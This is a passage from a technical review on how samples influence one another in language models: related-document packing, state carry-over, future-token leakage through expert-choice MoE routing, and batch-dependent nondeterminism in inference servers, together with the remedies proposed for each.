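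These results do not show that related neighbours are better than no neighbours, because Shi and colleagues did not include a masked model in their main comparisons. Zhao and colleagues compared a masked model with related packing, using a simpler search that matched documents by shared words within a limited buffer. Related packing clearly improved on random packing, but the masked model had lower average perplexity at both sequence lengths. On classification from examples, the two performed about equally with short sequences, and the masked model did better with long ones. A better search might close that gap, so the comparison does not establish that masking is better than related packing.

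In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text plus synthetic rewrites of each page. They either shuffled all the rewrites or joined each page's rewrites end to end, with the original last. In both arrangements, tokens could attend to other documents in the same context. With 32 rewrites per page, shuffling was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real data, and joining was equivalent to having 1.64 times as much.

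Kim and colleagues measured the benefit on ordinary web pages outside the training data, so it did not come from copying a neighbouring document during the test. The benefit also held for pages shorter than 600 tokens. Part of it came from longer training, which the joined texts allowed. With the settings that suited shuffled text, joining the texts still helped, but the advantage no longer grew with the number of rewrites.

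Trillion 7B, a model built mainly for Korean, applies the idea to languages. Only about a tenth of its 2 trillion training tokens are in languages other than English. Its developers feared that masks would block useful connections between languages, so they packed English and another language into the same sequence and left attention open between them. They call this cross-lingual document attention. The packing rule requires different languages but not a shared subject, so the texts are less closely related than those Shi and colleagues packed together.

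When Trillion 7B answered a question correctly in English, it also answered the Korean version correctly 77.5% of the time. Qwen 2.5 7B reached 77.4% after training on more than eight times as many tokens. This data efficiency cannot be credited to the open attention, because the *Trillion 7B Technical Report* tests data quality, data diversity and vocabulary size separately but includes no version of the model with ordinary masks. KORMo's developers say that the best treatment of document boundaries in multilingual training still needs study.

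### Models that carry a state

Recurrent and state-space models have no table of attention scores to mask. They read a sequence step by step and keep a summary of it, the state. In the simplest case,

h_t = a · h_{t−1} + b · x_t

where h is the state, x is the input, and a and b are learned. If a is 0.9, about 35% of the state at the end of one document is still present ten tokens into the next, and about 0.5% after fifty. A real model has many such channels, some of which may fade much more slowly.

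The state therefore crosses document boundaries unless the training program resets it. *Birdie* (2024), a paper on training state-space models, sets the state to zero wherever a new sample begins. Its models also process part of the text backwards, and a similar reset keeps information from flowing back out of the section they predict.

Carrying a state into the next piece of text makes sense when both pieces belong to the same document, but it can distort a comparison with models that don't carry one. In the tests in *Long Range Language Modeling via Gated State Spaces* (2022), the competing recurrent models read long documents in pieces of about 4,000 tokens and passed their state from one piece to the next, which gave them weak access to almost everything that came before. The new models started each piece without a carried state, so the paper calls the perplexity comparison "slightly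 unfair" to them.

### Lower loss from related or repeated text

Open attention between related texts can lower the measured loss (the average error per token) without making the model any better at predicting a text on its own. In the clearest case, two copies of a page share a sequence, and a left-to-right model can predict the second mostly by copying the first. A model that reads in both directions can use each copy to predict the other, because a word hidden in one is often visible in the other.

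Let f be the share of tokens that repeat text from earlier in the same sequence, L the usual loss and ε the small loss on copied tokens. The measured loss is then

(1 − f) · L + f · ε

With the invented values L = 3, ε = 0.1 and f = 5%, the loss falls from 3 to 2.855 and perplexity from 20.1 to 17.4. This improvement is larger than the one Zhao and colleagues got from the mask, and it can occur without any change to the model.

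Random packing seldom puts two copies of a document in the same context when the collection is large, but sorting by similarity does so systematically. Shi and colleagues found many near-duplicates among their web pages while looking for neighbours, and they report that removing them was crucial for good performance.

Duplicate documents can also make training loss misleading when they are in different sequences, though this effect comes from ordinary learning rather than cross-sample influence. The *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024) reports that training on web data with duplicates gave a lower training loss but a higher validation loss than training without them.

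Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how much duplicates within a sequence lower a reported loss. Evaluations also differ in whether such duplicates could affect them. Zhao and colleagues scored documents separately, as did Ding and colleagues, which rules the effect out. Shi and colleagues joined test documents in random order, so related texts could share a sequence only by chance. In the study of patient records, the unmasked model's validation loss was computed on windows with open attention and the masked models' losses on windows with boundaries, so the losses are hard to compare.

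Related text can also end up in neighbouring sequences. Attention cannot cross from one sequence to another, but several pieces of one long document may dominate a weight update. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes continuously packed long documents as the main hazard of joining documents and cutting them into sequences. Its remedy is to cut long documents at random points and shuffle the pieces across the whole training set before packing.

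## Mixture-of-experts routing: future tokens in the training signal

Under some routing rules, competition for experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can carry information from later tokens to earlier ones, even with a correct attention mask. This is a serious fault in a left-to-right model because it is supposed to predict those later tokens.

### Token choice and full experts

In token choice, each token goes to the K experts that score highest for it. This leaks nothing by itself. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) calls token choice the de facto strategy in modern language models.

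Token-choice routing can load experts unevenly, because the router picks experts for each token independently and may send many tokens to the same one. Large models spread their experts over several chips, which all have to wait for the busiest one, so designers often limit how many tokens an expert can accept. With T tokens in a group, N experts and K choices per token, an even split gives each expert KT/N tokens, and the limit is this number times a capacity factor. For 1,000 tokens, 16 experts and K = 2, the even share is 125 tokens, and a capacity factor of 1.25 raises the limit to 157, rounded up.

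An expert that is full drops any further tokens. If all of a token's experts are full, the layer passes the token's representation on unchanged. *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* (Zhou, Lei et al., 2022) reports over-capacity ratios of 20% to 40% for some experts, so those experts drop a significant portion of their tokens.

The standard way to even out the load is an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training error:

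L_balance = α · Σ_i f_i · P_i

Here f_i measures how many tokens went to expert i, P_i is the expert's average score, and α sets the strength of the term. Raising α makes the load more even but pulls the weights further from the values that would best predict text.

### When experts choose the tokens

Zhou and colleagues used expert choice, in which experts select tokens instead of tokens selecting experts. Each expert takes the KT/N tokens that score highest for it, so all experts have exactly the same load without an auxiliary loss. The amount of computation varies from token to token, and some tokens may be selected by no expert. In one of their models, 23% of tokens went to three or four experts and about 3% went to more than four. Training reached the same perplexity as with top-2 token choice in less than half the steps.

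The drawback is that a token's route now depends on all the other tokens in its group. Suppose an expert takes the two highest-scoring tokens from a group of four, and its scores for "the cat sat" are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. If the fourth word is "down", with a score of 0.2, the expert takes "the" and "sat". If the fourth word is "still", with a score of 0.8, the expert takes "the" and "still". The model predicts the fourth word from its representation of "sat", which contains the expert's output in the first case but not in the second. Later layers can learn to use this difference to identify which of the two words comes next.

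If the group includes several sequences, a token from an unrelated document can also displace "sat". This is cross-sample influence too, but it does not help predict the next word.

Zhou and colleagues listed the problem as a limitation of their method. The method selects from past and future tokens, so it "might not immediately apply to auto-regressive text generation", in which a model writes one token at a time and later tokens do not exist yet. They suggested collecting many sequences and putting the tokens of each sequence into different groups.

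Leaks of this kind are easy to miss. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Mask Is Not the Model* that access to future tokens lowers training loss and validation perplexity, which developers use to choose between models, and that the harm appears only once the model generates text or does other work. Checking the attention masks doesn't help. In a comparison, it detected none of the 96 faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced.

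### How much a route could carry

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, calculated how much information expert choice could pass on. They count the possible selections. Write R = K/N for the share of tokens that each expert takes. One expert then selects RT of the T tokens, which it can do in C(T, RT) ways, where C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose m items out of T. A choice among A possibilities can carry up to log₂ A bits, so N experts can carry, per token,

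I = (N/T) · log₂ C(T, RT)

To simplify this, write m for RT and expand the binomial coefficient:

C(T, m) = [T · (T − 1) · … · (T − m + 1)] / [m · (m − 1) · … · 1]

The numerator has m factors, each larger than T − m, which equals (1 − R)T. The denominator also has m factors, each at most m, which equals RT. The fraction is therefore larger than ((1 − R)/R) to the power RT, and

I > (N/T) · RT · log₂((1 − R)/R) = K · log₂((1 − R)/R)

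With K = 2 and N = 16, R is 1/8 and (1 − R)/R is 7. The result is 2 × log₂ 7, or about 5.6 bits per token in each MoE layer, and about 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 15 bits. Wang and colleagues conclude that the channel can carry enough information for each token to determine the next one.

The inequality gives a lower bound on the channel's capacity. In this example, the capacity itself is about 8.7 bits per layer for a long group. Neither number measures how much a trained model uses. To use the full capacity, a router would have to make its selections purely to send signals, but training also rewards it for sending tokens to suitable experts.

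### Smaller groups and an abnormal drop in loss

To find out whether training exploits the channel, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using expert choice with groups of different sizes. A group of 8,192 tokens covered four of their training sequences, a group of 2,048 covered one, and a group of 512 covered a quarter of one. With groups of 512, the loss was abnormally low, by about 10%. When they shuffled the tokens of the whole batch before dividing them into groups, the drop went away. (They write "mitigated" in the text and "eliminates" in a figure caption.)

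Shrinking the groups should have made the model slightly worse, since larger groups give the router more freedom and usually perform better, as Puigcerver and colleagues note. A leak would have the opposite effect, because in a small group a single token has more effect on which others the expert selects, and a token's competitors are mostly its near neighbours, including the ones it has to predict.

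Shuffling tests whether small group size helps by itself. Each group still holds 512 tokens, but they are drawn from across the batch, so a token rarely competes with its own successor. If the advantage came from group size alone, it would have survived shuffling.

Shuffling also makes each group a more representative sample of the text. The same side effect weakened the evidence from object detection, where an unrepresentative batch could explain a bad result. Here the result is suspiciously good, and it is hard to see why forcing every expert to take a fixed share of a single passage would improve predictions, so a leak is by far the most likely cause.

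The model used only a small part of the channel. DeepSeek's 1-billion-parameter model in the same study had a perplexity of 9.5, or about 3.2 bits of uncertainty per token. If the larger model was similar, a 10% drop in loss is about 0.3 bits per token, compared with a theoretical limit of 50. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the leak "fatal" because it destroys a model's ability to generalize and makes its scores unreliable. They do not report how well the model trained on small groups generated text.

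### Why the size of the group matters

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the bound in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*. Picking the highest-scoring tokens is equivalent to setting a cutoff and accepting every token whose score is above it. Later tokens can therefore affect an earlier one only by moving the cutoff.

Each routing decision reveals whether the cutoff is above or below that token's score. If every new token's score falls in the middle of the range still possible, each decision halves that range and so reveals one more bit of the cutoff. With infinitely precise numbers this could continue forever, and Sun and colleagues prove that routing can then reach the full capacity that Wang and colleagues calculated. Real computers store the cutoff in a finite number of bits, say 16. Since a token's route depends on future tokens only through the cutoff,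 one expert in one layer can then pass on at most 16 bits about the future in total, however many tokens are in the group.

For the example with 16 experts and nine layers, this gives a ceiling of 16 × 9 × 16 = 2,304 bits per group. That averages about 0.3 bits per token in a group of 8,192 tokens and 4.5 bits in a group of 512. Both averages are well below the 50 bits, but 4.5 bits are more than enough to account for the drop that Wang and colleagues saw. The ceiling also fits their finding that only the smallest groups caused problems.

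### Balancing by past load

Wang and colleagues' own solution keeps token choice and adds a bias b_i to each expert's score. The bias affects only which experts a token goes to, not how much weight their outputs get. After each training batch, the program counts the tokens c_i that each expert received, compares this with the average c̄, and updates

b_i ← b_i + u · sign(c̄ − c_i)

with u = 0.001. An expert that was too busy becomes a little less attractive in the next batch, and an idle one a little more. The timing is essential. If the program used the load of the current sequence, later tokens would again affect earlier ones.

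Compared with an auxiliary loss, the bias lowered perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50 in a model with 1 billion parameters and from 7.97 to 7.92 in one with 3 billion. It also spread the load far more evenly. In the smaller model, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 72% more than its even share with the auxiliary loss and 4% more with the bias. Wang and colleagues left expert choice out of the comparison because of the leak.

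### Predictors and thresholds

Other researchers wanted to keep expert choice because it lets a model spend more computation on some tokens than on others. One option is to use it only where the model has access to the whole text. According to *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024), one team adapted expert choice for T5's encoder, which processes the complete input, and kept token choice for the decoder, which generates the output.

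*Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) describes a model in which each block of layers processes only the highest-scoring tokens in a sequence. To generate text, the model has to decide whether to process each token before the later ones exist. The paper tests two ways to do this. One adds a term to the training loss that pushes the router's output above 0.5 for selected tokens and below 0.5 for the rest, so that 0.5 can serve as a fixed cutoff. The other trains a small extra network to predict from the token alone whether it would be selected. Both make generation possible, but training still selects from the whole sequence, so the model can still learn to rely on information from later tokens.

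Expert Threshold routing, which Sun and colleagues published in March 2026, takes later tokens out of the training step as well. Each expert has a stored cutoff c_i and accepts every token whose score exceeds it. After each batch, the program moves the cutoff slightly towards the value that would have given the expert its even share of that batch:

c_i ← 0.999 · c_i + 0.001 · (k-th largest score in the batch)

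where k is the even share. This is the same remedy as population statistics in batch normalization.

Sun and colleagues compared the routing rules in a model with 575 million parameters. At test time, all the expert-choice models used stored cutoffs, so no model could use later tokens.

| Routing in training | Tokens per group | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token choice, auxiliary loss | – | – | 2.892 |
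| Expert choice | 2,000 | 2.874 | 2.910 |
| Expert choice | 8,000 | 2.844 | 2.845 |
| Expert choice | 64,000 | 2.836 | 2.841 |
| Expert choice | 512,000 | 2.840 | 2.843 |
| Expert Threshold | – | – | 2.844 |

With groups of about 2,000 tokens, the test loss was 0.036 higher than the training loss. Either a leak or unstable routing would produce such a gap, but Sun and colleagues favour unstable routing. The cutoff varies between small groups, so the model trains with different routes from those used in the test. The training loss was also higher than with larger groups, rather than abnormally low as a leak would suggest. Wang and colleagues likewise saw no drop in training loss with groups of 2,048.

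With larger groups, expert choice beat token choice by about 0.05 even though it had no access to future tokens in the test. Its advantage therefore does not come only from leakage, and the leak seems to be more a defect of small groups than of expert choice itself. But a model trained with large groups still needs stored cutoffs to generate text, because a server does not have half a million tokens to rank at each step.

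Expert Threshold routing did about as well as expert choice with large groups. In a model with 2.4 billion parameters, it achieved a loss 0.067 lower than token choice, which Sun and colleagues equate to needing 1.6 times fewer training tokens. Later tokens could still affect routing early in training, because the stored cutoffs are unreliable at first and the model was trained with ordinary expert choice for the first 4,000 steps, about a fifth of the run. The groups in that phase were large, which should have kept any leak small.

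Sun and colleagues also review methods that change which inputs compete with each other in routing. In one, each expert chooses among the current tokens of different sequences, so no token competes with later tokens in its own sequence, but every route depends on the other sequences in the batch. Another, Lory, routes whole segments of text, choosing each segment's route based on the previous one.

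### Varying the computation with token choice

A model can also vary how much computation each token receives without ranking tokens against each other. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues, January 2026) adds "null" experts, which output zero and require no computation, to ordinary token choice. If a token's eight choices include five null experts, only three real experts process it. This depends on the token's own scores, so the method works the same way in training and generation.

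An auxiliary loss encourages equal use of all the experts, real and null, so the number of null experts sets the average saving. A model with N real experts needs N(1 − ρ)/ρ null experts for the real ones to fill a share ρ of the choices. With 64 real experts and ρ = 0.5, it needs 64 null experts.

Kilian and colleagues tested this on models that process both images and text, holding the average amount of computation constant. Image tokens made up 74% of all tokens, and many of them were uninformative. With null experts, the share of expert computation used for images fell from 74% to as little as 36%, although the router received no labels distinguishing image tokens from text tokens. In a longer run with ρ = 0.5, average scores rose from 85.9 to 87.2 on reading text in images and from 69.8 to 71.9 on counting objects.

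Adding more null experts kept lowering the training loss, but benchmark scores peaked at about ρ = 0.5 and fell below those of the ordinary model at ρ = 0.25. A leak probably explained the suspiciously low loss in Wang and colleagues' model. The routing rule here cannot leak, so a training loss that improves while benchmark scores decline is not enough to diagnose a leak.

### Diffusion language models

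Expert choice suits diffusion language models much better than left-to-right models. A diffusion model has the whole sequence present at every step, in training and in use, so an expert can always rank all the tokens in it. In April 2026, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues argued in *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* that diffusion models had inherited token choice from left-to-right models for no good reason.

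The ranking doesn't reveal the hidden tokens that the model has to predict either. The input contains only a mask marker in place of each one, so the scores at those positions can't reveal what the tokens are. Competition with visible tokens carries only information that attention already provides.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model with expert choice reached a given training loss in 10.6 hours, compared with 20.7 hours for token choice, mainly because no chip had to wait for an overloaded one. They also converted LLaDA-MoE, an existing diffusion model, to expert choice by changing only the selection rule, then trained it further. The change alone lowered its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 42% to 38%. After further training, its average accuracy on four tests was 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for the original rule after the same training, and it produced answers 1.3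 to 1.5 times faster.

Expert choice also lets the designer set how many tokens the experts take at each step. Giving them more when few tokens are still hidden lowered perplexity from 37.1 to 36.5 with the same average compute.

Expert choice is not a perfect fit for models that generate text in blocks, such as LLaDA2.0. It still works within a block, but a token must not depend on later blocks, so ranking the whole sequence would again leak information from later tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest expert choice within blocks and token choice across them, but have not tested this. If the experts choose tokens from several sequences at once, each sequence's output still depends on the others.

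### Capacity limits and other people's requests

Token choice can also have this last problem because of the competition for limited capacity that Puigcerver and colleagues describe. A request may lose its place in an expert to another user's request, so the same request can pass through different experts on different runs. This is a change in the computation itself, not a rounding difference, and an attacker who shares the batch may be able to exploit it.

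Capacity limits can also leak information about future tokens if an expert gives priority to tokens with high routing scores, because a later token can then displace an earlier one from the same sequence. Accepting tokens in text order prevents this.

In Soft MoE, designed by Puigcerver and colleagues, each expert processes weighted averages of all the tokens in one sequence, so tokens don't compete for places, none are dropped, and other sequences have no effect. However, each output depends on every token in the sequence, including later ones. This is not a problem for images, which Soft MoE was built for, but a left-to-right language model can't use the design without modification.

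Their remark about competing tokens led to a well-known guess about GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Users had noticed that it gave different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely next token. In August 2023 the developer Sherman Chann proposed in a blog post that competition for experts within a batch caused this variation. Best of AI's *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023), a summary of the post, gives the main evidence, which is that GPT-4's answers varied substantially more than those of other OpenAI models.

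OpenAI has not confirmed this. A Chinese report on the post, 机器之心's *你有没深入想过,什么造成了GPT-4的输出很随机?*, quotes an earlier reply from OpenAI's technical staff, who said they were also confused and suspected bugs or variation in optimized floating-point calculations. The report adds that a user had asked the same question about Codex, an older OpenAI model, in 2021. A user on OpenAI's forum, in *Why the API output is inconsistent*, names competition for experts and the order in which a chip adds numbers as plausible causes.

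Greater variation in GPT-4's answers fits Chann's explanation, but rounding could also account for it, because models can differ in how sensitive their answers are to rounding. Knowing that GPT-4 was an MoE model would not settle the matter, because Chann's explanation also requires that its experts had capacity limits and that tokens from different users competed for places in them. Rounding requires neither condition and can affect models without experts.

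## Batched serving: why the same prompt gets different answers

Rounding alone can make a language model give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The scores come from long sums, and rounding can make their totals depend on the order of addition.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, shows this with three numbers:

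(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Models usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ leaves it unchanged. As a result, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1 because the large numbers cancel first. Horace He added eight numbers, whose exact total is 0, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to 0.

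### How other requests change the order

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the GPU programs (kernels) that compute a language model's output hardly ever have processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The lab therefore rejects, for language models, the explanation programmers often gave for these differences, which was that this order can change from one run to the next. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave exactly the same bits each time.

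A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would give the same outputs twice. In practice, the load keeps changing, which changes the batch size, and kernels divide their sums differently for batches of different sizes.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, explain this with a kernel that uses two processors to add up rows of four numbers. When the batch has only one row, the kernel splits that row to keep both processors busy. One computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the kernel adds the two results. When the batch has four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds the numbers in each from left to right.

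Suppose the row contains 1,230, 4, 4 and 4, and the computer keeps three significant digits. Adding from left to right gives 1,234 each time, which rounds back to 1,230. If the row is split between two processors, the first adds 1,230 and 4 and rounds to 1,230, while the second adds 4 and 4 to get 8. Their sum, 1,238, rounds to 1,240. The total changes only because there are other rows in the batch.

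This happens in three parts of a language model:

- **Normalization.** Language models divide each token's features by the square root of their own mean square. If the batch has fewer tokens than the GPU has processors, a fast kernel splits each token's sum.
- **Matrix multiplication.** Each result is a sum of many products. A kernel usually gives each processor one tile of the output, such as 128 × 128 results. An output of 1,024 × 1,024 has only 64 tiles, too few to occupy a large GPU, so the kernel also splits the sums. For small batches, it may use different hardware instructions, which add in a different order internally.
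- **Attention.** Each new token requires a sum over all the earlier tokens in its text. A request adds only one token per step, so in a small batch the kernel splits the earlier text among several processors. The number of pieces depends on how many processors are free.

Attention's output also depends on how the server splits a prompt. If a server processes at most 8,192 tokens at a time and receives two prompts of 6,000 tokens, it may process all of the first prompt with 2,192 tokens of the second. LMSYS points out that the place where the server splits the second prompt then depends on the length of the first.

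The differences can be large when big numbers nearly cancel. Horace He multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix, then multiplied only the first row by that second matrix. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose terms reached about a million.

### From rounding to different text

Most rounding differences have no visible effect because the leading token is far enough ahead. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a near tie, in which a model continuing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" assigns a probability of 0.500 to "eggs" and 0.499 to "butter". A tiny change in the sums can reverse their order. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the recipe may differ too.

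Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. This produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

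All 1,000 answers were identical when the kernels always added numbers in the same order. Although Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, the variation cannot have come from tokens being excluded from full experts, because replacing the kernels was enough to remove it.

Batching rarely changes the chosen token at any single step. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched answers with a fixed reference for five models on three test sets. The batch changed the chosen token in 0.3% to 1.3% of steps, counting only steps before the two texts had diverged. At a rate of 0.5%, a change would occur about once in 200 tokens, so a long answer is likely to contain one. In four of the five models, the reference token was always among the batched run's top three candidates.

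Chu and colleagues also checked whether small errors build up in the KV cache, where the server stores intermediate results for attention. They found no such buildup before the first flip. After it, the cached values abruptly diverged from the reference because the two runs were processing different text.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to requests run alone with answers to the same requests under normal batching. The two answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

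A response's wording can change without changing its final answer. In the load test by Xin and colleagues, the wording changed in 790 of 1,319 responses, while the final answer changed in 33.

### Influence without the neighbours' content

These differences show that samples in a batch can influence one another, but not that information leaks between them. Thinking Machines Lab explicitly attributes the differences to batch size rather than to information leaking across the batch. Gond and colleagues likewise attribute them to how the computer adds up a token's own numbers, not to the values of the other tokens in the batch. Replacing a neighbouring request with another of the same length should therefore not change the answer, whatever the new request contains.

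A user who sees an answer change might at most infer something about the server's load or the length of other requests. Showing that someone could use these changes to read another user's text, or to learn about the provider's hardware or software, would require separate evidence.

In one case, the neighbours' values do enter the calculation. To save time, some servers store intermediate numbers in FP8, an 8-bit format, after dividing them by a scale that makes them fit. Xin and colleagues note that if the software computes one scale for a whole array at run time, that scale depends on every request in the batch. A single very large value in one request could then make the rounding coarser for all the others. They recommend separate scales for each token, or scales fixed in advance. Even with a shared scale, the neighbour's content affects the output only through that scale, and recovering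 any text from it would take a further step.

### What a fixed order costs

The most direct remedy is to write batch-invariant kernels, which use the same order of addition for every batch size. For attention, this means fixing the size of the pieces instead of their number. A text of 1,000 tokens then always has three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the GPU is.

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't use the fastest split for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with a batch-invariant version that had a better attention kernel. Horace He had not put much effort into optimizing the kernels.

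Estimates of how much batch-invariant kernels slow down matrix multiplication vary widely. Thinking Machines Lab reports that its kernels are about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues tested the same kernels on a matrix size from Llama-3.1-8B and measured a peak of 194 trillion operations per second, 63% below the standard library's 527 trillion.

LMSYS added the kernels to SGLang in September 2025 and reduced the average slowdown to 34% with two of the three attention kernels it tested. In one test with normal settings, 50 trials of the same prompt gave as many as 18 different outputs. In deterministic mode, every test gave only one distinct output. Even so, LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

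### Checking the output instead

Gond and colleagues object that this slows every request in the batch, even if only one needs a reproducible answer. They measured SGLang with 11 simultaneous requests. In normal mode, it produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 requests required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell by 56% to about 415.

LLM-42 generates text with the normal kernels and checks it afterwards. Most kernels add numbers in the same order for all batches of the same size, so a check that always processes the same number of tokens is reproducible. Suppose the server has generated three tokens since the last check. The checker computes them again. If the first matches and the second doesn't, it keeps the first, replaces the second with its own and discards the third. It also replaces the cached values for the tokens it has checked.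 The user receives only checked tokens. When one of 11 requests had to be deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

Checking many tokens at once is more efficient per token, but a mismatch wastes more work. The server had to recompute 6.8% of its tokens with 32 tokens per check and 46.4% with 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together.

MarginGate, a system by Chu and colleagues, reduces the checking further by checking a step only when the scores of the two leading tokens are close. The table shows how much time each method added on the same GPU with a batch size of eight.

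| Model | Steps that MarginGate checked | Added time, MarginGate | Added time, LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.9% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.6% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.1% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

The saving disappears for the last model, which more often has several tokens with close scores. MarginGate also gives a weaker guarantee than a fixed order of addition, because a flip at a margin above its threshold would go unchecked. Chu and colleagues set each model's threshold to the smallest tested value at which every answer in a calibration set matched the reference. They tested only temperature 0 and models without experts.

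### Is full batch invariance necessary?

Zhao and colleagues argue that it isn't. They distinguish two properties of a kernel F_n that processes n inputs. A batch-invariant kernel gives an input the same result whatever n is. A position-invariant kernel only has to satisfy

F_n(PX) = P · F_n(X)

for every reordering P of the batch X. In other words, if the batch size stays the same, an input's result doesn't depend on its place in the batch. Many fast kernels already have the second property but lack the first.

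Their system, CoRun (August 2026), therefore keeps the batch size constant. It processes each prompt by itself, then generates text in batches of 256 places, filling empty ones with dummy tokens. It also stops the attention kernel from splitting texts during generation, because the kernel is not position-invariant when it splits them. One generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds in vLLM's normal mode, 88.4 in its batch-invariant mode and 32.6 with CoRun. Across three large models, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than the batch-invariant mode's.

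With CoRun, each request gets the same output whatever else is in its batch, so the system as a whole is batch-invariant. Zhao and colleagues show that this doesn't require every kernel to be batch-invariant.

The method suits large jobs in which every request needs determinism, but it is inefficient on a quiet server. With one active request and more than 64 places, it was slower than the batch-invariant mode. Prompts also have to queue. In one test that began with 256 requests, CoRun generated no more than the first token of each answer in the first 30 seconds.

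Zhao and colleagues accept that LLM-42 is better when few requests need determinism or when the load varies. When all requests needed determinism, LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels in their test. Gond and colleagues had found it faster in all but one of their workloads. Model size and type may explain part of the difference. LLM-42 discarded 18% of the tokens it generated with Qwen3-8B and 45% with the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a rounding difference can make the router choose different experts, which changes the calculation much more than the rounding itself.

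The speed argument against deterministic serving has weakened since then. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are batch-invariant once chosen, and that answers vary because the server chooses the kernel according to the batch. Their system Detent (November 2026) fixes the few values that affect this choice, using settings tuned in advance for the expected traffic. Detent's typical time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the normal mode, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM. Some of the largest gaps come from overloaded servers, but at loads that each system could sustain, the deterministic modes still took at least twice as long as Detent in two tests. Settings tuned for the wrong kind of traffic made Detent up to 4.17 times slower than the right ones.

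### Support in current software

vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a page of the program's documentation, describes the feature as a beta version that operators have to switch on. It runs on many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, while an earlier version of the page from vLLM listed only NVIDIA's H and B series. The developers have tested it with models that include DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Llama 3 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models.

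A batch-invariant mode does not guarantee identical results for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the complete sets of token scores bit for bit. vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every test with Llama-3.1-8B, but no deterministic mode did with Gemma3-4B, a small Google model that is not on vLLM's list of tested models. The table shows how many comparisons matched for Gemma. "Cut" means that the server processed the prompt in differently sized pieces, and "cache" means that it reused stored results for part of the prompt.

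| Mode | Attention kernel | Batch | Cut | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | FlashAttention 3 | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, normal | FlashAttention 3 | 81 of 296 | 42 of 90 | 2 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 10 of 14 |
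| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 9 of 14 |

A mismatch in the scores often leaves the text unchanged, and Qin and colleagues say that mismatches show the limits of a mode and are not necessarily bugs. Their system, Vosti, has machine-checked proofs that a request's scores depend only on its own text, under stated assumptions about the hardware and compiler. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models but was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes.

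Xin and colleagues found another gap, in SGLang's seeded sampling. Above temperature 0, SGLang chooses tokens at random, and a fixed seed should make those choices repeatable. But outputs changed in all 20 tests where one other request in the batch used a different sampling method.

New kernels can reintroduce batch dependence. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on GPU kernels that AI agents wrote, reports confirmed violations of batch invariance in released kernels, with several causes.

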